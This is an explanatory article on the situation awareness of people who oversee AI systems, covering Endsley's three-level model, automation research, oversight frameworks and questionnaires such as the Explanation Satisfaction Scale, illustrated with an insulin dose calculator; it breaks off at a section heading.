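# Situation awareness of people who use and oversee AI systems

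## What situation awareness is and what overseeing an AI system involves

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from military aviation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, now apply it to air traffic control, anaesthesia, driving, power grids and the use of artificial intelligence.

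For someone who uses an AI system, the situation includes the information the system has taken in, what it is doing with that information and what it will produce. Many researchers regard awareness of these things as the basis of oversight, which means monitoring a system and stepping in when its processing or output is wrong or harmful. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body of the United States, calls awareness of AI systems critical to overseeing them. This claim is worth testing because people can feel well informed and be mistaken, understand a fault and do nothing about it, or stop a faulty system by luck.

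In AI safety research, the nearly identical phrase "situational awareness" usually refers to a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) classes this as one of four functional capacities of AI systems.

### Three levels

Most work on situation awareness starts from a definition that Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer, published in 1988. In 1995 she built a full model around it of how people gain and lose awareness. The definition has three levels. Level 1 is "perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". For example, a pilot on approach reads the altimeter and the distance to the runway. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean for the person's goals. The pilot understands that the aircraft is too low for this distance. Level 3 is projection of what will happen shortly. The pilot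 foresees that, at the present rate of descent, the aircraft will touch the ground short of the runway.

The same levels apply to a machine that processes information. Many people with diabetes use a small program, often called a bolus calculator, to work out how much insulin to inject before a meal. Its arithmetic is far simpler than a machine-learning system's, so one can state exactly what a user knows and does not know about it. The numbers below are illustrative, not dosing advice.

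A user enters a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate. The calculator holds a setting of one unit of insulin for every 10 g, which gives 6 units. The user's blood glucose is 180 mg/dL against a target of 120, and one unit lowers glucose by 40, so the correction is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 units. That makes 7.5. But insulin works for several hours, and 2 units from an earlier injection are still active. The calculator subtracts them:

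60/10 + (180 − 120)/40 − 2 = 6 + 1.5 − 2 = 5.5 units

Perception means seeing the inputs (60 g, a glucose of 180, 2 units active) and the proposed dose of 5.5 units. Comprehension means knowing how the calculator got from the inputs to the dose, and in particular that the dose is lower than the meal and correction amounts combined because the 2 units already in the body will also lower glucose. Projection means predicting both how the body will respond and what the calculator would do with different inputs. With 5.5 new units and 2 old ones, glucose should settle near 120 after the meal. If the user entered the same meal and glucose reading with no insulin active, the calculator would return 7.5. Researchers use the term "information processing awareness" for the part of situation awareness that concerns how a system turns information into a result.

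A user who does not know about the subtraction but can do the rest of the sum will get 7.5 units and see 5.5 on the screen. The displayed dose is correct, but it looks 2 units too low. If the user overrides it and injects 7.5 units, 9.5 units will be active when only 7.5 are needed. The extra 2 units will lower glucose to about 40 mg/dL, which is 80 below target and low enough to cause confusion or loss of consciousness.

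Suppose instead that a fault kept the earlier injection out of the calculator's record, so it subtracts nothing and proposes 7.5 units. This matches the user's own sum, so the user accepts it and again ends up at 40 mg/dL. Someone who knew about the subtraction would have expected a lower number, remembered the earlier injection and checked why the calculator hadn't subtracted the 2 units.

So one gap in understanding leads the user to reject a correct dose and accept a dangerous one. General advice about trust would not fix this gap. Advice to trust the calculator more would prevent only the first mistake. Advice to double-check every dose would fail because the user would check with the same incomplete sum, which makes the faulty dose look correct.

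In a third case, the user has noticed over the months that the calculator "runs low" and has stopped wondering why. A different fault now makes it count the earlier injection twice, so it subtracts 4 units and proposes 3.5. The user injects 3.5 without questioning it, and their blood sugar rises to about 200. Long experience has taught this user what the calculator's outputs usually look like, which is enough on ordinary days but doesn't help them tell a normal deduction from a doubled one.

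### Awareness, mental models and performance

The belief that the calculator subtracts active insulin is part of a mental model, a person's lasting beliefs about how a system works. Knowing that it has just subtracted 2 units because of an injection at eleven o'clock is situation awareness. The National Academies committee describes the mental model as fairly stable and the situation model as one that the person has to keep updating. The mental model supports situation awareness because the user relies on it to know to look at the line for active insulin and to interpret the number there.

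Either can fail without the other. The user in the example had a deficient mental model, and paying more attention to the screen would not have made up for it unless the screen showed the subtraction. Another user may know the rule but still not look at the active-insulin line on a given day. Training can help the first user, while the second needs a better display or fewer distractions at dinner.

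Mental models also go out of date. If an update changed the calculator so that active insulin could cancel the correction but never reduce the dose for the meal, the same inputs would now give 6 units, and a user who had learned the old rule would expect the wrong dose. When a system learns or its makers change it often, users can rely less on what they have learned and have to check more each time. The committee makes a similar point about tasks that pass back and forth between person and machine, where the person also has to keep track of who is doing what.

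Explainable AI research develops ways to show people how a system reached a result, for instance by listing the inputs that most affected a loan decision. Situation awareness is the person's own understanding, so even a clear explanation from the system may not improve it if the person reads in a hurry.

Awareness is also distinct from the decision that follows it and from the outcome. In Endsley's model, it is the main basis for decisions but does not guarantee good ones. Someone who understands the 5.5 completely may still inject 7.5 because they are tempted by dessert. The reverse case is more common and more of a problem for researchers. A user who understands nothing and injects whatever the screen shows will do well whenever the calculator works, so a long run of good outcomes is weak evidence of awareness.

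Critics have argued for decades that explanations based on situation awareness can be circular. An investigator might infer from a pilot's wrong response that the pilot lost awareness, then use the loss of awareness to explain the response. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately, for example by pausing a task and asking questions that have right and wrong answers, and then testing whether it predicts performance. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which it did. Other researchers objected that the analysis included only positive and statistically significant correlations. If so, the 47 studies show that awareness can predict performance, but not how often it does.

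There is a wider dispute about whether the three levels describe anything real in the mind. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews that together covered at least 477 studies, and every one of the reviews referred to Endsley's definition. They call her model the most influential in the field, and they also report that the field has no operational definition that everyone accepts. Some critics regard situation awareness as a mere label for a collection of mental processes. Others think that the levels cut up something that works as a continuous cycle, in which expectations steer what people look for and what they find changes their expectations. (The user who expects a deduction, and so goes to look for it, fits that description rather well.)

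A more radical alternative, distributed situation awareness, locates awareness in the whole system of people, tools and displays. On that view, the patient and the calculator together may be aware of the 2 active units even if the patient is not. This is a reasonable way to study a control room, but it suits oversight less well, because oversight needs a person who can tell that the rest of the system has gone wrong. The individual account, with its three levels, is more useful for that purpose, even if the borders between the levels are drawn partly for convenience.

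### From the cockpit to automation

American fighter pilots back from Korea and Vietnam are said to have described situation awareness as the deciding factor in air combat. A pilot had to recognize an opponent's current move and anticipate the next one a fraction of a second early. As autopilots and flight computers took over more of the flying, crews also had to keep track of what the automation was doing. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study of autonomy in future air operations, pilots mistook the automation's mode and failed to predict what it would do, sometimes while paying close attention to it. Even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their navigation and guidance systems.

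A pilot who flies by hand moves the controls, sees the aircraft respond and corrects, in a continuous loop. When the autopilot does this instead, the pilot watches from outside that loop. If something then goes wrong, the pilot is slow to notice it and work out what has happened, and so intervenes late. This difficulty with attention is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Esin Kiris studied situation awareness in 1995 using a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the automation was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who work out an answer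 take in the situation differently from people who review an existing one.

The U.S. Air Force study lists that shift as one of three causes. Another is the interface, which often leaves out information the person needs and gives little feedback on the system's state. The third is monitoring itself, since vigilance can begin to fall after as little as 30 minutes.

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators' situation awareness drops and they become less likely to be able to take over when they have to. One response is to automate less than is possible. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate arrangements in which person and computer share control, as a way to keep operators involved.

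These findings apply to some current AI tools more than others. A driver who supervises a self-driving car is in much the same position as the pilot. A person who asks a program for a dose, a diagnosis or a paragraph is not watching a continuous process, so the 30-minute decline in vigilance hardly applies to them, but passive processing does. Someone who has let the calculator do the sums for three years has had little reason to think about where 5.5 comes from, and each correct dose makes them less likely to check the next one.

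### Overseeing, and who does it

To monitor an AI system, a person has to notice that something is wrong and find out what. To intervene, the person also needs the time, means and authority to change the outcome. An intervention can be as small as refusing one dose the system proposes, or it can mean doing the task by hand, changing a setting or switching the system off.

Some systems are too fast, or handle too much data, for anyone to catch an error before it takes effect. The National Academies committee describes people overseeing such systems as "on the loop". Nobody expects them to prevent individual errors, but they may be able to turn the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. This weaker form of oversight requires less awareness of each output and more awareness of whether the outputs as a whole have begun to go wrong.

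The overseer may be the end user, such as the patient with the calculator, who sees one case at a time and bears the consequences. It may be a dedicated supervisor, such as a diabetes nurse who reviews forty patients' records every week, or a control room operator. Or it may be the developer's staff, who watch error reports and logs from all users and can correct or withdraw a version. Laws such as the EU AI Act give some of these people formal duties.

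Each of them needs to know different things. The patient needs to know that the calculator subtracts active insulin and whether it has done so correctly tonight. The nurse needs to spot the patient whose glucose keeps falling after dinner. The developer's engineers need to notice that earlier injections have been disappearing from the record since the last update, a pattern that no single patient could see. Endsley defines awareness in a team by whether each member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. As the committee observes, it doesn't help if someone on the team has the information but the person who needs it does not. The engineers who wrote the subtraction into the calculator understand it completely, but they aren't there when the patient sees 5.5 and decides that it must be a mistake.

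## The theoretical case that oversight depends on awareness

Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, asked what the EU AI Act's demand for human oversight requires of the people who do the overseeing. Their answer was that these people need awareness of how the system processes information. The extent to which users perceive, understand and predict that processing, they wrote, "is the basis for their ability to oversee this system". The argument takes up only a few sentences of their paper. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

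1. People regulate their actions by what they take a system to be doing.
2. Overseeing a system consists of such actions, for example accepting a result, checking it, changing it or switching the system off.
3. Therefore, the ability to oversee a system rests on perceiving, understanding and predicting its processing.

Calero Valdez and colleagues assume the first premise ("we postulate") and report no experiment that tests it. But it has a long background in psychology, where control theories of behaviour hold that people compare the situation they perceive with the one they want and act to reduce the difference. The second premise is only implicit in the paper, but few people would dispute it.

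The conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises alone. The first premise covers false beliefs as well as true ones, and a false belief doesn't give users the ability described in the conclusion. The diabetes patient who thinks the calculator just adds up the meal and correction amounts bases every decision on that belief and injects too much. So the argument needs a further premise, that actions guided by a belief reliably go well only if the belief is accurate enough. This is easy to accept, but it doesn't specify how accurate the belief has to be or what it has to be about.

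The word "basis" is also ambiguous. It could mean that situation awareness is necessary for oversight, that it is sufficient, or merely that it usually helps. Calero Valdez and colleagues probably don't mean that it is sufficient, since they welcome a definition of controllability that includes the user's influence over a system as well as the detectability of its state. They prefer awareness to existing measures such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire on which users rate a system's explanations, because awareness is a state of the person.

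### Feeling informed and being informed

In his doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, Tim Schrills (2025), who co-wrote the 2024 paper, separates actual information processing awareness from subjective information processing awareness (SIPA). SIPA is the user's experience of being enabled by a system to perceive, understand and predict its processing, and the user may be mistaken. He argues that people decide whether to use a system according to their SIPA, because they act on their own perceptions, but that human supervision depends on correct awareness. He concludes that control over a system is at particular risk when subjective and actual awareness diverge.

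Distinguishing subjective from actual awareness repairs the argument. Users decide whether to step in based on how well they think they understand the situation, but whether stepping in is right depends on how well they actually understand it.

The main danger is overestimating one's awareness. A patient who wrongly feels sure of how the calculator works has no reason to look anything up before overriding a correct dose. Another patient understands the deduction for active insulin but doubts her understanding, and phones the diabetes nurse about a 5.5 that she could have explained herself. That wastes time, and in the long run she may give up a useful tool, but she injects nothing dangerous. A third patient has no idea how the calculator works and knows it. Felt and actual awareness agree, and oversight is still poor, but this patient has a reason to ask for help. Schrills compares such overestimation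 to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think that they understand how something works better than they do.

SIPA also varies from one situation to the next. If an update removed the active-insulin line from the screen, the calculator might feel less transparent to a patient, even though their mental model was as good as before. It would be more worrying if the display added a page of figures that left the patient feeling better informed without showing the deduction. Calero Valdez and colleagues similarly warn that large amounts of information may lead users to judge a result favourably without verifying it.

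### Why more reliable automation can be harder to oversee

An older model of how oversight depends on awareness, Endsley's Human-Autonomy System Oversight model, comes from research on vehicles and aircraft. She published it in *From Here to Autonomy*, which also describes the automation conundrum. In the model, the design of the automation affects the operator's situation awareness, which in turn affects how well the operator oversees the automation and intervenes. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) notes in its summary of the model that workload also matters.

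In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) says operators have to be aware of the system and its environment, the state of the task, and the state of the automation. In her view, they often have a poor understanding of the automation's state and actions.

Reliability weakens awareness because operators who have watched a system work for months trust it and look at it less, especially when other tasks are waiting. Endsley allows that this loss of awareness may be intentional. It may even be sensible when the operator has plenty of other work and the system hardly ever fails. A high level of automation also lowers engagement, with the shift to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris suspected in 1995. Both effects leave the operator out of the loop when the system fails.

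Trust in turn depends on awareness. Endsley argues that for trust to be well founded, an operator has to know whether the automation is currently working, whether it is receiving good data, whether conditions are within the range it was built for and whether its actions will serve the operator's goals. An operator who has stopped monitoring the automation can't answer these questions, and so has no grounds for trusting it less when it deserves less trust.

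More reliable automation can weaken oversight, as the conundrum holds, and still make the road safer. Endsley's presentation includes figures from road tests of automated cars in California. They count disengagements, occasions on which the automation stopped driving and a person took over. Google's cars drove 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that every disengagement was a failure the driver had to catch, and that drivers in 2015 would have missed 10% of them. One failure would then have gone uncaught every 12,440 miles. Drivers in 2017 would have had to miss 45% of failures for uncaught ones to be as frequent. Weaker oversight becomes a problem when a company or a regulator relies on the supervisor to deal with the remaining failures, because those are the ones for which the supervisor is least prepared.

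Endsley's remedies include displays that make the automation's modes and limits stand out, and help with the switch to manual control. She also wants interfaces to provide transparency (why is the system doing this?), understandability (what is it doing?) and predictability (what will it do next?). Schrills pairs the same properties with perception, comprehension and projection, and the transparency model of Jessie Chen and colleagues sorts display contents by the same three levels. But Schrills, unlike Endsley, calls a system transparent if users can perceive the information it works with. An insulin calculator that lists 60 g of carbohydrate, a glucose level of 180 mg/dL and 2 units of active insulin is transparent in this sense, but its user may still not know why it suggests a particular dose.

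### A control loop shared by person and machine

Whether a model based on cockpits and cars applies to today's AI depends on how much AI differs from earlier automation. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) argues that AI worsens the old problems of automation without changing their structure. For instance, using a neural network to run a heating system makes it harder to tell when and why a heater will switch on, but people have had that difficulty with automation for decades.

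Their Integrated Information Processing model describes people and machines in the same terms, as control loops. A technician at an industrial oven reads the thermometer, compares the reading with a target temperature and adjusts the fuel. An automatic controller does the same. Each loop has an input function that forms a picture of the current state, a reference function that contains the goals and the methods for judging that picture, and an output function that acts on the difference. A person and an AI system that work on one task share a loop, and three qualities describe how well they fit together:

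- **Input adequacy:** person and system have, in total, enough sufficiently correct information for the task.
- **Reference consonance:** the objectives and methods of one do not contradict those of the other.
- **Output operativity:** both are able to act in a way that benefits the task.

With the insulin calculator, input adequacy fails if an earlier injection is missing from the record and the patient has forgotten it too. Reference consonance fails if the calculator's target glucose is 120 but the patient, who is about to go running, would rather stay at 150. Output operativity fails if the calculated dose is 5.5 units but the patient's insulin pen delivers only whole units.

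The model adds a mechanism to the first premise of the 2024 argument. In the model, users have a preferred level of each quality and try to make up any shortfall they sense. Schrills and Franke give the example of people who received warnings from COVID-19 contact-tracing apps and worked out whether they had worn a mask at the time, a factor the usual risk scores left out. Programmers who use AI code assistants run tests and add logs to supply information about their project that the assistant can't see. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because many theories would predict that people fill in information they notice is missing.

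The corrections depend on what users perceive, so the gap between felt and actual awareness reappears here. Some bad cases also satisfy the definitions. Suppose the calculator's record is missing the eleven o'clock injection, but the patient remembers it. Between them they have all the information, so the input is adequate as defined, but the patient will still take an overdose if they don't realize the calculator lacks the entry. Reference consonance has a similar weakness. A patient who has never heard of active insulin is in perfect agreement with a badly designed calculator that never subtracts it. The first patient needs information processing awareness, which here means knowing what has reached the calculator, while the second needs to know something about insulin.

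Schrills and Franke present the model as a conceptual framework and a design aid, "not as a fully validated predictive theory". They leave it to future experiments to establish whether the three qualities are separate dimensions, whether they predict behaviour better than established concepts do, and how to measure them. For now, researchers can use the model to generate hypotheses about oversight, but not as evidence for them.

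### What an overseer needs besides awareness

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, started from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk, and asked what a person needs in order to achieve it. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has all of the following:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
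- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation in which they have to decide.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

The first three, they argue, together make a person morally responsible for what happens. Effective oversight then amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

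Epistemic access includes awareness of a system's processing, as well as knowledge of the available interventions, their likely effects and sometimes the social norms for judging a risk. A patient might understand the calculator completely and not know how to override it. Sterz and colleagues allow overseers to be unsure or ignorant about parts of the situation as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. This is a reasonable standard for how accurate awareness has to be, but anyone who uses it has to say in advance how much knowledge is enough. Otherwise, the only evidence that an overseer knew enough will be that they succeeded.

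If Sterz and colleagues are right, awareness is not enough for oversight, because one of the other conditions can still fail. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that the workplace ignores by default. They also describe a supervisor of self-driving vehicles whose job is so dull that no normal person could stay focused on it.

People can also run out of time to intervene. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they could take over. At 100 km/h, a car travels 750 metres in that time, so the driver may not understand the situation until after a crash. Skill matters too. In research on remote ship monitoring that they also cite, experienced operators were better at putting off unnecessary interventions when several alarms went off at once.

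Motivation is harder to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies Sterz and colleagues' conditions to the design of overseers' work, and recommends giving overseers motivating and satisfying experiences to make good intentions more likely. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated oversight task that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Power over a system may therefore change how well informed people feel, which complicates the view that awareness comes first and action follows.

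Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turned the conditions into a practical framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. They describe overseers as looking for cues that something is wrong and gathering evidence until it warrants an intervention. They treat this as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell real signs of trouble from noise. Monitoring can succeed only if the relevant cues are available to the overseer, who must also detect them and interpret them correctly.

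Each precondition can fail separately. If a calculator never displays active insulin, the cue is unavailable. If it displays active insulin in small grey type, the cue is hard to detect. A patient who reads "active insulin: 0" two hours after an injection and concludes that there is nothing to worry about has detected the cue but misinterpreted it. A clearer screen would make the cue easier to detect but would do little to prevent the misinterpretation.

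Detection and interpretation correspond roughly to perception and comprehension in Endsley's definition. The framework has no separate step for projection, though overseers have to judge how likely and severe a problem is. Availability depends on the display and the organization around it, so an overseer can lack awareness through no fault of their own.

The framework also has two preconditions for intervention. Overseers must be able to act, which takes authority, expertise, willingness, coordination with others and a correct understanding of the situation. The intervention must also be feasible without unacceptable drawbacks. The obstacles that Gaube and colleagues mention include productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

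Because the steps follow one another, a weak one limits the value of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cue is available in 90% of failures, and the overseer detects 90% of those cues and correctly interprets 90% of the ones they detect. They then recognize 73% of failures. If they have the time and authority to act in only half of these cases, they stop about 36% of all failures. Perfect awareness would raise that to 50%, while more time and authority could raise it to 73% without any improvement in awareness.

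The agreement among these models is less impressive than it looks because several of them share authors. Schrills worked on the 2024 argument, the Integrated Information Processing model and the 2026 framework. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both the 2026 framework and the four conditions. Endsley developed her model separately, through work on aviation and driving.

### Overseeing by checking outputs

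Someone who knows nothing about a system's processing can still oversee it in some cases, contrary to a strict reading of the 2024 argument. For example, if a program reports that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check the answer without knowing how the program found them. Several of the cues that Gaube and colleagues list also require no knowledge of what goes on inside the system. An overseer may notice that outputs have drifted from their usual distribution, that a result breaks a rule of the field, or that it disagrees with a valid external benchmark.

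The insulin calculator can be checked this way too. A patient who remembers the earlier injection, and knows that it is still lowering their glucose, can work out the whole dose by hand and compare the result, 5.5, with the calculator's. This catches both the missing deduction and the doubled one, whatever the patient believes about the calculator's method. The check requires knowledge of the task and a separate record of the inputs. But the calculator then saves the patient no work, because they have done the whole calculation themselves.

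Output checks are therefore most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. They are less useful when people learn the right answer late or never. A company that rejects an applicant on a system's advice won't find out how good an employee that person would have been. Comparing results for many applicants may show that the system turns down women more often than equally qualified men, but it won't show which part of the system to repair. A patient with a glucose sensor can see that an insulin dose was too large and eat some sugar, but only after the injection. Knowing how the calculator arrived at the dose could have kept the patient from injecting too much.

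Knowing how a system processes its inputs also helps people decide which results to check. Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, 10 of them wrong, and an overseer has time to check 50. Checking at random will find half an error on average. But if the overseer knows that the system handles a certain kind of input badly, and such inputs account for 100 of the results and 8 of the errors, 50 random checks within that group will find 4 errors on average. Even here, a reliable confidence score could substitute for awareness by directing the checks equally well.

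*Don't blame me* suggests that limited epistemic access may be less of a problem when people oversee a system mainly to improve performance. When the aim is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, the paper recommends prioritizing the overseer's understanding and causal influence.

Awareness of a system's processing is hard to replace when overseers must act before anyone can check the result, when they can check only a few of many results, or when they have to choose a repair. Stopping a faulty system often requires much less. A defender of strict necessity could reply that people who check outputs predict the system's behaviour from its track record, and so have awareness of a sort. But this stretches "awareness of processing" to cover anything a person might know about when a system goes wrong, which makes the claim less informative.

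### Objections to the concept of awareness

Some critics reject situation awareness as an explanation. John Flach argued in 1995 that it is circular. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004 and classed situation awareness, along with complacency, as a folk model, an everyday label that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that folk models explain one broad label by another instead of breaking it down into parts that researchers can measure. This makes them hard to refute and easy to apply to almost any accident.

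Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust are viable scientific concepts supported by a large body of evidence. They argued that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance and use it to diagnose why an operator makes mistakes. An overloaded operator needs less to do, while one who has lost track of the automation may need a better display or more involvement in the task.

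Endsley's own reply, in 2015, dealt largely with complaints about her model. She told critics who read its three levels as a linear sequence that they are not strict stages. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) recommends the concept of situation awareness for research on AI, but still describes her model as "cartesian" and its processes as distinct and linear.

The replies show that researchers can use the concept without circular reasoning, but not that all of them do. The 2024 argument is open to the objection because its first premise, that people act on what they believe is happening, comes from everyday psychology. The premise is probably true, but it doesn't establish how much awareness improves oversight, or in which tasks. Establishing that requires separate measures of awareness and oversight. It would count against the theory if people with high measured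 awareness caught no more errors than others, or if people with almost no awareness regularly did just as well.

A different objection comes from distributed situation awareness, the theory of Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues that awareness belongs to the whole system. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* illustrates the idea with an airliner's flaps. The pilot pulls a lever, and machinery works out the fine adjustments from the aircraft's weight and angle. The pilot doesn't know the details and doesn't need to, provided the right information reaches the right place at the right time. The theory also holds that one part of a system may compensate when awareness in another part gets worse.

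This seriously challenges any claim that an overseer must personally understand the processing. If a glucose sensor sounds an alarm in time, the patient survives an overdose without learning about active insulin. But compensation works only if the parts don't fail together. The sensor provides independent protection because it takes its own measurement. A second program that reads the same faulty injection record will confirm the wrong dose, so somebody has to know which of these safeguards the patient has.

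Gaube and colleagues accept part of the distributed view. They divide oversight into layers in which a radiologist corrects individual reports, developers watch for a gradual decline in a model's performance, and compliance officers enforce legal duties. Nobody has to understand everything, but each layer still depends on people who can recognize the problems assigned to them and pass on those they can't solve.

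### Which description of a neural network counts

A patient can learn the formula that the calculator uses, but a neural network has no comparable formula that a person could learn. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. If such a tool runs on a neural network, a complete description of its processing would list the network's numerical weights and every calculation it performs on the brightness values in the scan. That description would be accurate, but no radiologist could use it to predict any of the tool's mistakes.

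Explanations of individual results are easier to grasp. Shapley values, for example, divide a result among the inputs according to how much each contributed. Calero Valdez and colleagues point out that designers can display these values in various ways, and ask which displays might convince people that a system is fair without helping them detect unfair decisions. Highlighted regions on a scan raise the same doubt. They show the radiologist which part of the image influenced the score, but not whether the network responded to blood or to a bright streak left by the scanner.

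A radiologist might also know how the tool tends to behave, for instance that it misses thin layers of blood close to the skull (an invented example). This kind of knowledge is probably the most useful for oversight, because the radiologist can use it to decide which scans to re-examine. But it concerns the tool's behaviour more than its processing, and a radiologist could learn it from past outputs alone.

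Schrills and Franke treat a neural network as part of the machine's reference function. They accept that a person and a machine may represent the same goal or method differently and still work well together. Problems arise when the person can't tell whether the two representations agree. A patient using the calculator can compare two sums, but a radiologist who looks for a certain texture has no common form in which to compare it with the millions of weights a network has learned.

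This creates a problem for the distinction between felt and actual awareness. To say that a user's confidence exceeds their understanding, researchers need a standard of correct understanding, and for a neural network that standard depends on which description they choose. A radiologist who knows the tool's typical errors has no awareness of its processing by the first standard but a good deal by the last. Researchers studying oversight should choose the description that best allows users to predict errors in the task at hand, and they should choose it before they test anyone. The questionnaire that Schrills developed to measure SIPA leaves the choice to the user. Two radiologists could both agree that "the system's information processing was comprehensible to me", one thinking of the highlighted regions and the other of the bleeds that the tool tends to miss.

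## Questionnaires that measure awareness and explanation satisfaction

The simplest way to find out how well informed users feel is to ask how far they agree with a list of statements. The method suits felt awareness because only users can report their own experience, but its results depend heavily on wording. Users judge a text when they rate "The explanation is complete" and themselves when they rate "I understand the system". "The system was predictable for me" is somewhere in between. The argument for replacing the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS) with the SIPA scale is based largely on such differences.

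### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

To assess whether an AI system explains itself successfully, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) recommends measuring the quality of the explanations, users' satisfaction with them, users' mental models, their curiosity, their trust and reliance, and the joint performance of person and system. The paper's Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS) measures satisfaction, defined as "the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system".

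They distinguish satisfaction from explanation goodness. Independent experts judge goodness with a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions, without reference to any particular user. Users judge satisfaction after working with the system. They consider both judgments necessary because whether a text explains anything depends on what its reader needs, already knows and is trying to do. An engineer might approve a help page that gives the insulin calculator's formula, but it might not help a patient who wants to know why tonight's dose is 5.5.

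The published scale has eight statements. Slightly shortened, they are:

- From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has enough detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the system.
- It is useful to my goals.
- It shows me how accurate the system is.
- It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Users answer on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with a neutral midpoint. The ESS is still used. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, used all eight statements, translated into German.

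Hoffman and colleagues argue for measuring satisfaction because they hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If they are right, satisfaction scores can help locate a failure. When users perform badly with an explanation that experts approved, low satisfaction would suggest that the explanation didn't meet the users' needs. High satisfaction would suggest a problem at a later step, perhaps a mental model that feels right but is wrong.

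Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues don't claim that satisfied users are well informed. They treat the assessment of mental models as a separate task, including in the journal version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) adds that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where justified. An explanation that left patients happy with a faulty calculator would do harm. The ESS was not designed to measure actual understanding, so studies that use it alone shouldn't draw conclusions about understanding.

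The ESS is widely used, but the evidence that it measures satisfaction well is limited. Hoffman and colleagues first showed nine candidate statements to 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. They rated each statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful or unnecessary. Many found the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" confusing, and the final scale does not include it. It was the only statement for which agreement would have been a criticism of the explanation.

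Average approval ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across groups of raters, on an index from −1 to +1 with a recommended minimum of 0.50. The index counted ratings of "useful" as well as "essential" as approval, which made high scores easier to reach. Only three of the raters called themselves psychologists. The ratings show that specialists in explainable AI considered the statements relevant, but do not show how users would respond to them.

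Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of .86. This statistic usually lies between 0 and 1 and is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. The same passage gives an average correlation of .71 between statements, but with eight statements that would produce an alpha of about .95. An alpha of .86 would require an average correlation of about .43. One of the figures may be a misprint. Either figure would mean that people's answers to the eight statements are reasonably consistent with each other.

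A final test checked whether good explanations score higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's own institute rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. Experts had written the good explanations, and Hoffman and colleagues had written the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the published scale has eight statements worth up to five points each, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but ratings from eight people on a different version are not enough to show that.

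Their materials also include an example of how a satisfying explanation can mislead. In the bad explanation of hurricane forecasts, computers look up earlier storms in a database and choose the path that storms from the same starting point followed most often. In the good one, a mathematical model divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates what happens at every boundary between them. The bad explanation is short and easy to follow, so a reader who knows nothing about weather forecasting might well find it more satisfying, but it would leave them with a false mental model.

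Users may not clearly distinguish the qualities in the eight statements either. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of explanations that describe what would have had to be different for a system to reach another result. Participants rated each quality separately instead of using the ESS. Across 30 scenarios, overall satisfaction correlated with ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. People may form a general impression of an explanation and rate each quality based on it.

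### The SIPA scale and its six statements

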